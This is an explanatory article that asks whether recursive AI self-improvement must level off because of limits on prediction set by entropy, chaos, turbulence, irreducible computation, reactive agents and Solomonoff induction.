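# Does recursive self-improvement approach a limit set by the unpredictability of the world?

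## What is the claim that self-improvement approaches a limit?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building AI. Many writers expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise of machine capability far beyond the human level. Some authors object that the rise must level off. They argue that the world is partly unpredictable to any mind, so if a system already forecasts as well as anything could, a smarter successor would forecast no better.

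The idea of the explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

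Good left the repetition implicit. Ord (2026) makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at AI research and everything else. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to cover cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where machines do all of it, including those where the gains quickly taper off.

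Good's argument allows for self-improvement to approach a limit. Even if every machine designs a better one forever, the improvements could shrink so quickly that ability never passes a ceiling, just as the numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on keep rising but never reach 1. Growth without bound requires the further assumption that the improvements do not shrink too fast. Good concluded only that machines would leave people far behind, which could happen even with a ceiling, provided it is far above human ability.

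### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

Calling self-improvement "asymptotic" can mean two nearly opposite things. An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches ever more closely, and it can be horizontal or vertical. If it is horizontal, capability rises towards some level but never passes it. A vertical asymptote marks a date before which capability would pass every finite level. Ord calls this singular growth.

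Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published a toy model of singular growth in 1985. In Ord's retelling, AI researchers run on computer chips and do all the work of making chips faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real process would run to infinity like this. Modellers typically expect the equation to stop fitting before then. Ord notes that even Ray Kurzweil, a futurist closely associated with the phrase "technological singularity", thought a literal singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

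The same process can have both kinds of asymptote, depending on how it is measured. Ord's example is a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes until, on some date, it makes none. Its accuracy rises to 100%, while its mean time between failures goes to infinity on the same date. Ord calls this infinity a coordinate singularity, a term from black hole physics, because it is an artefact of the chosen measure. So a claim that self-improvement approaches a ceiling needs to specify what is being measured. For the argument from unpredictability, the natural choice is the quality of forecasts, for which information theory has an exact unit.

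### How much of a bad forecast can intelligence repair?

A forecaster's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A forecaster who gave that outcome 50% loses 1 bit, one who gave it 25% loses 2 bits, and one who was certain of it loses nothing. Being certain of a wrong outcome gives an infinite loss, which discourages forecasters from overstating their confidence.

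Now let $p_i$ be the true probability of outcome $i$. Entropy is the average uncertainty of the outcome, in bits, for someone who knows these true probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

This is also the average log loss of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. For a forecaster who reports other numbers, $q_i$, the average splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i \;=\; H(p) \;+\; \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

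Expected log loss equals the entropy of the event plus the divergence of the forecast from the true probabilities. The divergence, or excess loss, is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities exactly. A better forecaster could remove only the excess loss, because the entropy depends on the event and not on the forecast.

A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.881 bits per toss. The table gives the average loss of five forecasters, each of whom announces a fixed chance of heads on every toss.

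| Announced chance of heads | Log loss per toss (bits) | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| 60% | 0.912 | 0.031 |
| 65% | 0.889 | 0.008 |
| 70% | 0.881 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.103 | 0.222 |

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 50% can improve by at most 0.119 bits per toss. Most of that gain comes early. Moving from 50% to 60% halves the error in the stated probability and removes about three quarters of the excess loss. Halving the error again, by moving to 65%, saves only another 0.023 bits. A forecaster who says 90% does worse than one who says 50%, because 90% is far too confident for an event this noisy.

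The figure of 0.881 bits applies to a forecaster who sees only the record of past tosses. A high-speed camera that measured the coin's spin as it leaves the thumb could reduce the uncertainty, because the chance of heads given that spin may be nearer to 0 or 1. Irreducible uncertainty is therefore relative to a set of observations. It is the uncertainty that remains for the best possible predictor with only those observations.

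In a sequence, past outcomes can help predict the next one. Suppose a coin repeats its previous result 90% of the time. In the long run, half of all tosses are heads, so a forecaster who ignores the past predicts heads with 50% probability and loses 1 bit per toss. A forecaster who remembers the last toss loses only 0.469 bits on average. This is the entropy rate, the entropy per step given everything that came before. More than half of the apparent randomness was a pattern that the first forecaster missed. Outside such toy cases, the true probabilities are unknown, and a forecaster can't tell from a record of losses alone how much is due to noise and how much to missed patterns.

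### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument for a ceiling can be stated exactly.

1. Some uncertainty remains for every predictor, however intelligent.
2. Self-improvement removes only excess loss.
3. Intelligence depends on prediction, so a bound on prediction is a bound on intelligence.
4. The bound is near enough to present abilities to shape the takeoff, the period in which machines pass from roughly human ability to whatever lies above it.

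The loss of the $n$th system in the chain is $L_n = H + E_n$, where $H$ is the entropy and $E_n$ is the excess loss. $H$ is greater than zero (premise 1), and the loop lowers $E_n$ without changing $H$ (premise 2). Since $E_n$ cannot fall below zero, the total gain across all generations cannot exceed $E_0$, the excess loss of the first system. For the coin this is 0.119 bits, no matter how many links the chain has or how long each takes. Premise 3 extends the bound from forecasting to intelligence as a whole, and the conclusion is that there will be no unbounded explosion.

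The argument needs all three premises. Without the first, improvement might continue until the system could forecast everything perfectly, however far ahead. The argument is meant to exclude such omniscience. Without the second, a system might lower the entropy, for example by installing the camera or by laying the coin heads up instead of tossing it. (The second premise also raises the question of whether a system can remove even the excess loss by rewriting itself, without new data.) Without the third, the bound would apply only to forecasting.

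Premise 3 also requires that perfect forecasts would bring only a finite amount of whatever one means by intelligence. A loose dependence of intelligence on prediction is not enough. If capability were measured as one divided by the excess loss, it would go to infinity as the forecasts improved by their last thousandth of a bit, just as the mean time between failures goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%. A limit on the loss per forecast also doesn't limit how many forecasts a system can make in a day.

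Premise 3 usually rests on a definition of intelligence. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from a well-known one by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Sotala interprets this in terms of learning and prediction. On this reading, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can learn, from as few observations as possible, which of its actions will bring the most reward. A limit on prediction would then limit every skill that consists of choosing well. But the agent only has to predict the results of its own actions, which is a much narrower task than predicting the world.

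The separate conclusion that there will be no *dramatic* explosion also needs premise 4. A coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so someone who starts by saying 50% can gain 0.989 bits a toss, more than eight times as much as with the 70% coin. The first two premises hold equally for both coins, but the coins differ in headroom, the distance between present performance and the best performance possible. We therefore can't infer from the existence of a floor under the loss how far below us that floor lies.

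Few dispute that intelligence cannot grow to infinity, if Ord is right about what modellers believe. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability or unlimited memory and computing power, while still being bound by the laws of physics. Any limit on such a system also applies to every weaker one, which makes it a convenient test case for premise 1. The contested conclusion is that the limit is close enough to prevent a dramatic rise, and only this conclusion contradicts Good. Ord points out that a curve may level off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, in which case a model of explosive growth could still describe most of the climb.

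Ord also lists ceilings that have little to do with unpredictability. Silicon chips may reach their limit far below what physics allows, and neural networks may reach theirs far below the best algorithm for the same computing power. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge. Energy is finite, since a solar system has only one star. Self-improvement may also stall because of some weakness in the AI that began it. Ord places hard prediction problems, in chaotic systems or among other agents, under the limits of intelligence itself, which is the highest ceiling. An intelligence explosion that stopped early would therefore be poor evidence for premise 4, because one of the lower ceilings might have stopped it.

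### Anderson, Lawrence and the versions that followed

Sotala traces the argument to two early statements, one by Monica Anderson, head of the AI company Syntience, in *H+ Magazine* in 2010, and one by Neil Lawrence in 2016. In Sotala's account, both argue that the complexity of the environment sets a fundamental limit on predictability and hence on intelligence. Past a certain point, extra intelligence brings only limited benefit, because an agent would have to spend exponentially more resources to evaluate a vastly growing number of possibilities.

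Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, made his case in a review of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed machines that greatly exceed people in virtually every domain. Lawrence complained that Bostrom never defined intelligence, and he defined it himself as the use of information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. Making such decisions requires predicting what would happen after each option. An exact simulation of the world becomes exponentially more complex the further ahead it runs, so any real predictor uses simplified models that leave most of the world out. Each simplification adds what Lawrence called model uncertainty, the unknown way the world will differ from the model. These errors accumulate as the forecast extends further ahead, and beyond some point they overwhelm it. More computing power then helps little,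 because in his view reducing model uncertainty takes exponentially more computation.

Lawrence compared self-improvement with toolmaking. People have long used machine tools to make better machine tools, a loop of the same form as Good's. The tools' precision went far beyond what a craftsman could achieve by hand, but it did not become infinite. He expected the singularity to saturate in the same way, and the level at which intelligence would stop rising was an open question.

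Lawrence tended to agree with Bostrom that saturation would come far above present human intelligence. He doubted only that the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom's book suggests. He observed that machines already forecast the weather far better than unaided people do, and nobody finds this unimaginable. Lawrence, who gave one of the argument's two founding statements, thus accepted its first three premises but in effect rejected the fourth.

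Anderson's and Lawrence's reasoning also conflates two obstacles that the log-loss identity separates. Entropy sets a minimum expected loss that no predictor can beat, whereas an exponential increase in the computation required only slows progress. If each further day of foresight took ten times the computation, a system whose computing power grew tenfold each year would gain a day of foresight every year indefinitely. Progress would reach a limit only if some of the uncertainty were irreducible or the supply of computation stopped growing.

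Extreme foresight is easy to rule out. Foresight Institute's *Visualizing the Cosmic All* argues that no mind could match the Arisians, superintelligent beings in E. E. Smith's *Lensman* novels who could predict five years in advance that a kitten would jump onto the lap of a man in a barber's chair and jostle the barber's arm. It gives several good reasons, including quantum physics and rivals with equal computing power. But a machine could fall well short of the Arisians and still forecast far better than any human.

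*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) goes further than Lawrence and argues for premise 4 outright. It treats prediction as the main purpose of cognition and concludes that superintelligent machines may predict and plan only marginally better than people. It argues partly from chaos, the extreme sensitivity of some systems to their starting conditions, and partly from an experiment with Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish played itself 100 times, and each game stopped after 20 moves to give a mid-game position. It then looked for the best next move under limits on how many board positions it could examine. A move counted as correct if it was one of three found by a far longer search, which examined about 17 billion positions in some four hours. Accuracy rose steeply at first and then flattened. A search of about 8 million positions was as likely to find a correct move as a search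 of a billion.

The experiment clearly shows diminishing returns, but it is weak evidence for a ceiling set by the world. Chess has no randomness or hidden information, so none of the remaining error is entropy. The same engine also supplied the correct moves, so the results would not reveal a blind spot shared by its short and long searches. The paper also mentions that AlphaZero, a neural-network program by the AI company DeepMind, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. Since a program with a different method played much better, the flattening looks more like the ceiling of one way of playing chess, which Ord would classify as a limit of an algorithmic paradigm.

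In response to this argument, Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. The existence of limits does not imply, Sotala argues, that people are anywhere near them or that AI would take long to go from below human ability to above it.

Even a low limit on self-improvement might allow large effects. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concedes that a machine able to foresee the stock market five seconds ahead of its competitors could dominate trading. The paper also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of the games.

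## Which uncertainty about the world can no intelligence remove?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, with unlimited ability to calculate. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect. Premise 1 of the argument for a ceiling is that no real system can be like this. At least five obstacles prevent it, and better reasoning, better sensors and more computing affect each one differently.

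| Source of uncertainty | Better reasoning | Better sensors | More computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum randomness | No help | No help | No help |
| Chaos | No help once the laws are known | Helps, but very slowly | Helps only as far as the sensors justify |
| Unmeasured variables | Helps a little, by inference from traces | Helps if traces remain | Helps a little, by the same inference |
| Computations with no known shortcut | Helps only if a shortcut exists | No help | Helps |
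| Agents who react to predictions | Helps while they have habits | Helps if they reveal their choice early | Helps while they have habits |

Quantum randomness is the only uncertainty that none of the three can remove. Quantum mechanics gives a radioactive atom a fixed chance of decaying within a given time, and no earlier measurement can improve the forecast. Over one half-life the chance is 50%, so even the best forecaster loses 1 bit on average. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics posit hidden causes, but they give any observer the same probabilities.

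This randomness averages out over large numbers of atoms. Of 10²⁰ such atoms, half will decay in one half-life, to within about one part in ten billion. Quantum events make everyday objects unpredictable only if something amplifies them, as chaos does.

### How fast chaos amplifies an error

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) analyses a ball that moves without friction among three round disks arranged in an equilateral triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between neighbouring disks is 5 cm. The ball keeps a constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk.

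Take two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance $db_0$ apart. If a ball's path passes the centre of the disk at a distance $b$, the ball strikes the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$. The two balls therefore strike at angles that differ by $d\theta = db_0/(R\cos\theta)$, which is at least $db_0/R$. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so their new paths diverge by $2\,d\theta$. They then travel at least a distance L to the next disk, and the gap between them grows to

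$$db_1 \;\ge\; 2L\,d\theta \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 \;=\; 5\,db_0$$

Every bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, so after N bounces it has grown at least 5ᴺ-fold. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows at least 244 million-fold in twelve bounces, to 2.4 cm or more. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

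Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits any intelligence to predicting about 22 bounces of the ball. Heninger puts the limit at 12, on the grounds that the principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But the principle sets a minimum only for the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in velocity, and this minimum is smaller for heavier objects. For a pinball of about 80 grams, it is roughly 7 × 10⁻³⁴ square metres per second. The ball's position could therefore be certain to 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than an atom, while its velocity remained certain to less than 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second. Twelve bounces is closer to a limit on manufacturing, since the ball and the disks consist of atoms. The correction barely weakens Heninger's argument, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

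Treating the ball as a quantum wave doesn't make its position predictable either. According to Heninger, the wave spreads at the same rate as the classical error, until it covers the whole table and gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

The predictor would also have to account for everything outside the table. The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the molecules of a gas unpredictable after about 50 collisions. For ideal billiard balls, the gravity of people standing near the table is enough to make their paths unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

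### What a thousandfold better sensor buys

The pinball calculation is a case of a general rule. In a chaotic system, a small initial error $\delta_0$ grows roughly exponentially, so after a time $t$ it is $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. The growth rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $\Delta$. Setting $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives the predictability horizon:

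$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision. A sensor that is $k$ times better adds $(\ln k)/\lambda$ to the horizon, however good the old sensor was. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, a sensor that is a thousand times better adds the time an error takes to double ten times. In the pinball game, that is 4.3 bounces.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
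|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 1 picometre | 14.7 |

The same rule may apply to weather forecasting, where accuracy has improved linearly. Heninger and Johnson guess that computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

### Is the weather worse than chaotic?

Under the logarithmic rule, improving the sensors can extend the forecast horizon without limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that for some fluids the horizon does have a limit. Two nearly identical states of such a fluid would become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a fixed time, and shrinking the initial difference would not extend that time.

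Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, retell a simple argument for this. Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and small eddies turn over faster than large ones. An error in eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as large in about the time that the smaller ones take to turn over. Each halving of size multiplies the turnover time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. If the largest eddies turn over in a time $T_0$, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest after

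$$T_0\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + 0.63^3 + \dots) \;\approx\; 2.7\,T_0$$

The sum is finite, so the prediction horizon is finite too. Observing every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size gives 99% of that horizon, and finer observations, no matter how precise, add less than 1%.

Below about a millimetre, viscosity smooths the air and the logarithmic rule applies again, but errors grow so fast at this scale that the rule is useless in practice. By Valadão and colleagues' figures for the atmosphere, extending the horizon by one $T_0$ would require dividing the initial error by a number with more than 13,000 digits. Long before the initial error became that small, the random motion of molecules would be the largest source of error. In their simulations, two flows with identical starting states still drift apart if this random motion differs.

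*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on predicting the weather to Jule Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. Lorenz's 1969 work made the limit famous, although he later acknowledged that his model left out processes that matter for real weather. More realistic models have since given slightly longer limits, about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

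Machine-learning models have reopened the question. They learn from about 40 years of past weather rather than solving the equations of the atmosphere. Experts long doubted that this could work, and by one estimate it would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. Neural networks learn a general rule instead, so the estimate applied only to forecasting by searching for a match.

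Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a neural network by Google DeepMind, to look for forecasts beyond the two-week limit. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state of the atmosphere to bring GraphCast's forecast closer to the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in measuring the atmosphere. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and every forecast improved. In 61 cases they extended the adjustment over 32 days of weather. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, by the usual standard of a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal weather.

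Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method adjusts the starting state using the following month's weather. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what one can predict from observations of the present. Much of the adjustment also compensates for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They also applied the average of all the adjustments to every forecast, which doesn't require knowing the weather that followed each one. This reduced the error by only 1 to 2%.

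The two authors acknowledge that they cannot find the right starting states in real time. But they argue that if small errors really ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for longer. They think small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. However, GraphCast doesn't amplify small errors as the atmosphere does, so its results aren't good evidence for this. The experiment shows that GraphCast has some path that stays close to the real weather for a month, but not that a forecaster with slightly wrong measurements could find that path.

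*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why such models miss the rapid growth of small errors. Their training data leave out the smallest and fastest air motions, so the networks learn how these motions affect large-scale weather on average but not how quickly they spread errors. The team tested this explanation on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables with about a seventh of the error of networks trained on the full data. But errors grew about eight times more slowly in these more accurate networks than in the true system.

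Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. It consists of four separate networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With one-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in physics-based models, but the forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. (Some of this loss may have another cause, since the one-hour network has to run 24 times as often and can add its own errors each time.)

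Models that generate many possible forecasts have a similar weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a leading physics-based system over five days in the summer of 2021. The models' forecasts spread apart realistically at scales of thousands of kilometres, but at small scales they poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of errors. The comparison is weak evidence because it used a single starting date, but it fits the explanation that Hassanzadeh and colleagues give.

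A model that lacks the atmosphere's fastest error growth is poorly suited to measuring how far ahead the atmosphere is predictable. The work of 2025 and 2026 therefore doesn't change the estimated limit of roughly two to three weeks, though it adds doubt about the large scales. Machine learning has, however, improved practical forecasts. According to Chen and colleagues, machine-learning models beat the best physics-based ones for up to ten days ahead and run as much as 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

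### Computations with no known shortcut

Even a forecaster who knows a process's rules and starting state exactly sometimes can't predict its outcome. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation reaches the result faster than running the process step by step. He has suggested that such processes are why complex systems are hard to understand.

Computational irreducibility prevents a system from skipping steps in a calculation, but the system can still do them faster. The resulting uncertainty does not set a ceiling on prediction, because enough computing removes it. For example, if nobody has computed a particular digit of π, a forecaster can only give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, and so loses 3.32 bits. The entropy is zero because the definition of π already fixes the digit, so the entire loss is excess loss.

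It is also hard to know that a shortcut doesn't exist. *The Structure of Opacity* points out that no general procedure can decide this for every process, so "no shortcut known" usually means that nobody has found one yet. The essay's example is a chess neural network with 270 million parameters, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations and reached grandmaster level in fast games without looking ahead. It remained weaker than Stockfish, which the essay takes as a sign that nothing can fully replace searching through future moves. But the network also shows that much of that search is unnecessary for playing well.

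A less detailed question may have a shortcut. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. They merged neighbouring cells into larger ones and found rules that the larger cells followed, even for irreducible automata. Some of the resulting automata were easy to predict. Physicists often leave out detail in the same way. The review *Prediction* (2010) notes that each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but a physicist can still calculate the air pressure.

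Forecasters can also answer coarse questions about chaotic systems, because the long-run statistics of these systems are often predictable even when their exact path is not. Heninger and Johnson list two exceptions. The statistics may change unpredictably over time, or the system may settle into one of several patterns depending on how it started.

### Agents who react to being predicted

In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the second player chooses heads 60% of the time. A first player who notices this can win 60% of the rounds by always playing heads. But if the second player tosses the coin instead of choosing, any first player, however intelligent, wins only half the rounds on average and predicts the tosses with an average log loss of at least 1 bit per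 round.

Here the opponent decides how unpredictable to be. A person who faces a much better predictor has good reason to start choosing by coin toss, so greater intelligence on one side can make the other side less predictable. A quantum coin would keep the opponent's choices unpredictable permanently, while a computer's pseudo-random numbers would do so only until the predictor worked out how the computer generated them.

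A public forecast can also change the event it predicts. A market forecast may move the market, and an election forecast may change who votes. But the forecaster can often allow for this. Suppose publishing a predicted turnout of $x$ percent leads to an actual turnout of $f(x)$ percent. If $f$ is continuous, some $x$ satisfies $f(x) = x$, and publishing that number makes the forecast correct. This method fails for a yes-or-no prediction about someone who hears it and always does the opposite, although a secret prediction could still be right.

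David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, turned this kind of contradiction into a theorem about every possible predictor. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) defines an "inference device" as two functions of $u$, the complete history of the universe. $X(u)$ is the device's setup, including the question asked, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a quantity $\Gamma(u)$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, some setup guarantees that the answer is yes exactly when $\Gamma(u) = \gamma$.

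Every device has something it cannot infer. If a device is asked whether its own answer will be no, it will be wrong whether it says yes or no. Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot both infer each other if they can be set up independently. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice will say yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will say no. Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong.

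Both theorems would hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices with unlimited computing power. Wolpert (2007) explains in *Physical limits of inference* that this is because the devices are part of the universe they make inferences about. Laplace's intellect therefore cannot exist inside the world it predicts.

This proves premise 1 in the narrow sense that no system can be certain to answer every question correctly. It does little to show that the ceiling is low. The first theorem guarantees only that each device fails on some question, which may be a question about its own answer. It sets no minimum average loss on questions about proteins, weather or anything else outside the device. The second theorem matters more in a world with several powerful predictors, because at most one device in an independent group could infer all the others.

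### Why the limit depends on what one can observe

Conditional entropy measures how far the limit depends on the predictor's observations. It is the average uncertainty about an outcome $Y$ that remains after one has observed $X$:

$$H(Y \mid X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much $X$ reveals about $Y$. It is never negative, so an additional observation cannot raise the entropy on average.

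The coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.881 bits per toss. Suppose the high-speed camera reveals two equally common kinds of spin, one that lands heads 95% of the time and one that lands heads 45% of the time. Their entropies are 0.286 and 0.993 bits, an average of 0.640. Seeing the second kind leaves the forecaster less certain than before, but the camera still saves 0.242 bits per toss on average. That is about twice the 0.119 bits that a forecaster who began by announcing 50% could save through perfect reasoning without the camera.

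Premise 2, that self-improvement removes only excess loss, therefore holds only for a system with a fixed set of observations. How much a system gains by building better instruments depends on the source of the uncertainty. One new camera may remove much of the uncertainty about a coin toss, but making a sensor a thousand times better extends a pinball forecast by only four bounces, and barely extends a forecast of turbulence that the system already observes in fine detail.

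New instruments also can't measure what no longer exists. *The Structure of Opacity* points out that the world sometimes destroys information or never records it, so many different pasts fit the evidence that remains. Some observations also take time, however intelligent the observer. Researchers usually have to run a trial to learn how a new drug affects the whole body, and they can't finish it before the patients' bodies have responded.

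## How close can an ideal predictor come to the limit, and how fast?

A new forecaster has to infer the true probabilities from past outcomes, so even a perfect reasoner has some excess loss until it has enough data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to make these inferences from any sequence of data.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Suppose the data are a sequence of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's predictor combines every rule a computer could use to assign probabilities to the next symbol. Some rules are deterministic, such as "alternate 0 and 1", and others are random, such as "print 1 with a probability of 70%". The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each rule starts with a weight of $2^{-K}$, so ten extra bits reduce the starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. After each symbol, the predictor multiplies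 every rule's weight by the probability the rule gave to that symbol. Its forecast is the weighted average of all the rules' forecasts.

The table shows how this would work with only three rules, after the data 01010101. The program lengths are invented.

| Rule | Program length (bits) | Starting weight | Probability given to the data | Share of weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁸ | 11.1% |
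| Alternate 0 and 1 | 10 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 88.8% |
| Alternate for eight symbols, then print only 1s | 20 | 2⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.1% |

The fair coin starts with 97% of the weight because its program is the shortest, but after eight symbols "alternate" has far more. The third rule fits the data equally well but gets almost no weight because it is more complicated. The predictor gives a 94% probability to the next symbol being 0.

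Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, instead defines the predictor's probability for a sequence as the chance that a computer would print it if coin tosses supplied the program. Coin tosses are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so simple explanations count for more. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain that the probabilities under the two definitions differ by at most a constant factor.

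### The convergence theorem

Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the true rule gives to the data $x$, and let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to them. The predictor's average includes the true rule with a weight of $2^{-K}$, so

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K}\mu(x) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad -\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + K$$

The predictor's total log loss is at most K bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the true rule from the start, however long the sequence. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states the bound with an additional constant that doesn't depend on the amount of data.

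Solomonoff's convergence theorem, published in 1978, limits the error in the probabilities themselves. Let $\xi_t$ and $\mu_t$ be the probabilities that the predictor and the true rule give to a 1 at step $t$. The squared difference between them is never more than half the excess loss, measured with natural logarithms. Adding up the expected squared differences over all steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,K \ln 2 \;\approx\; 0.35\,K$$

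Solomonoff and Hutter both give this constant. Rathmanner and Hutter give twice this constant because they count the error in the probability of a 0 as well as the equal error in the probability of a 1.

If the shortest program for the true rule is a million bits long, the average excess loss over the first billion predictions is at most about 0.001 bits. The loss from entropy remains, so the predictor's loss on the coin that lands heads 70% of the time approaches 0.881 bits per toss. The theorem applies to every process whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and the predictor needs no prior information about which process it faces.

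### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff writes that the error after n symbols must shrink faster than 1/n. This is slightly too strong, because a finite total allows an occasional large error at any stage. Rathmanner and Hutter state more carefully that, for sequences without randomness, the probability of a wrong symbol at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

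A late burst of errors is likely when the subject changes. Solomonoff's example is a system that has answered many questions about algebra and then faces questions about linguistics. A rule that can answer both kinds has a much longer program than one that covers only algebra, so K is larger and the theorem allows many new errors. Past data can also make a complicated process easy to predict. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, a sequence repeats one image whose shortest description takes about a million bits. The general bound allows errors in proportion to that length, but the predictor should make very few more after it has seen the image once.

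K also depends on the programming language. If a language had a one-letter command for the true rule, K would be tiny. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That length matters little for a long sequence but can exceed the length of a short one. Solomonoff treats the choice of language as useful, because researchers can reduce the error by building what they already know into the language.

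No computer can run the predictor, and this is the largest obstacle. The predictor adds up the weights of infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print another symbol. A computer can add up more and more of the weights, but it cannot calculate how much is missing. Solomonoff's practical advice is to find the programs with the greatest total weight in the time available. His *Abstracts of Selected Publications* claims, in its summary of a 2009 paper, that the problem "in no way inhibits" practical prediction. But the convergence theorem covers only the exact predictor, and an approximation can miss the true rule altogether.

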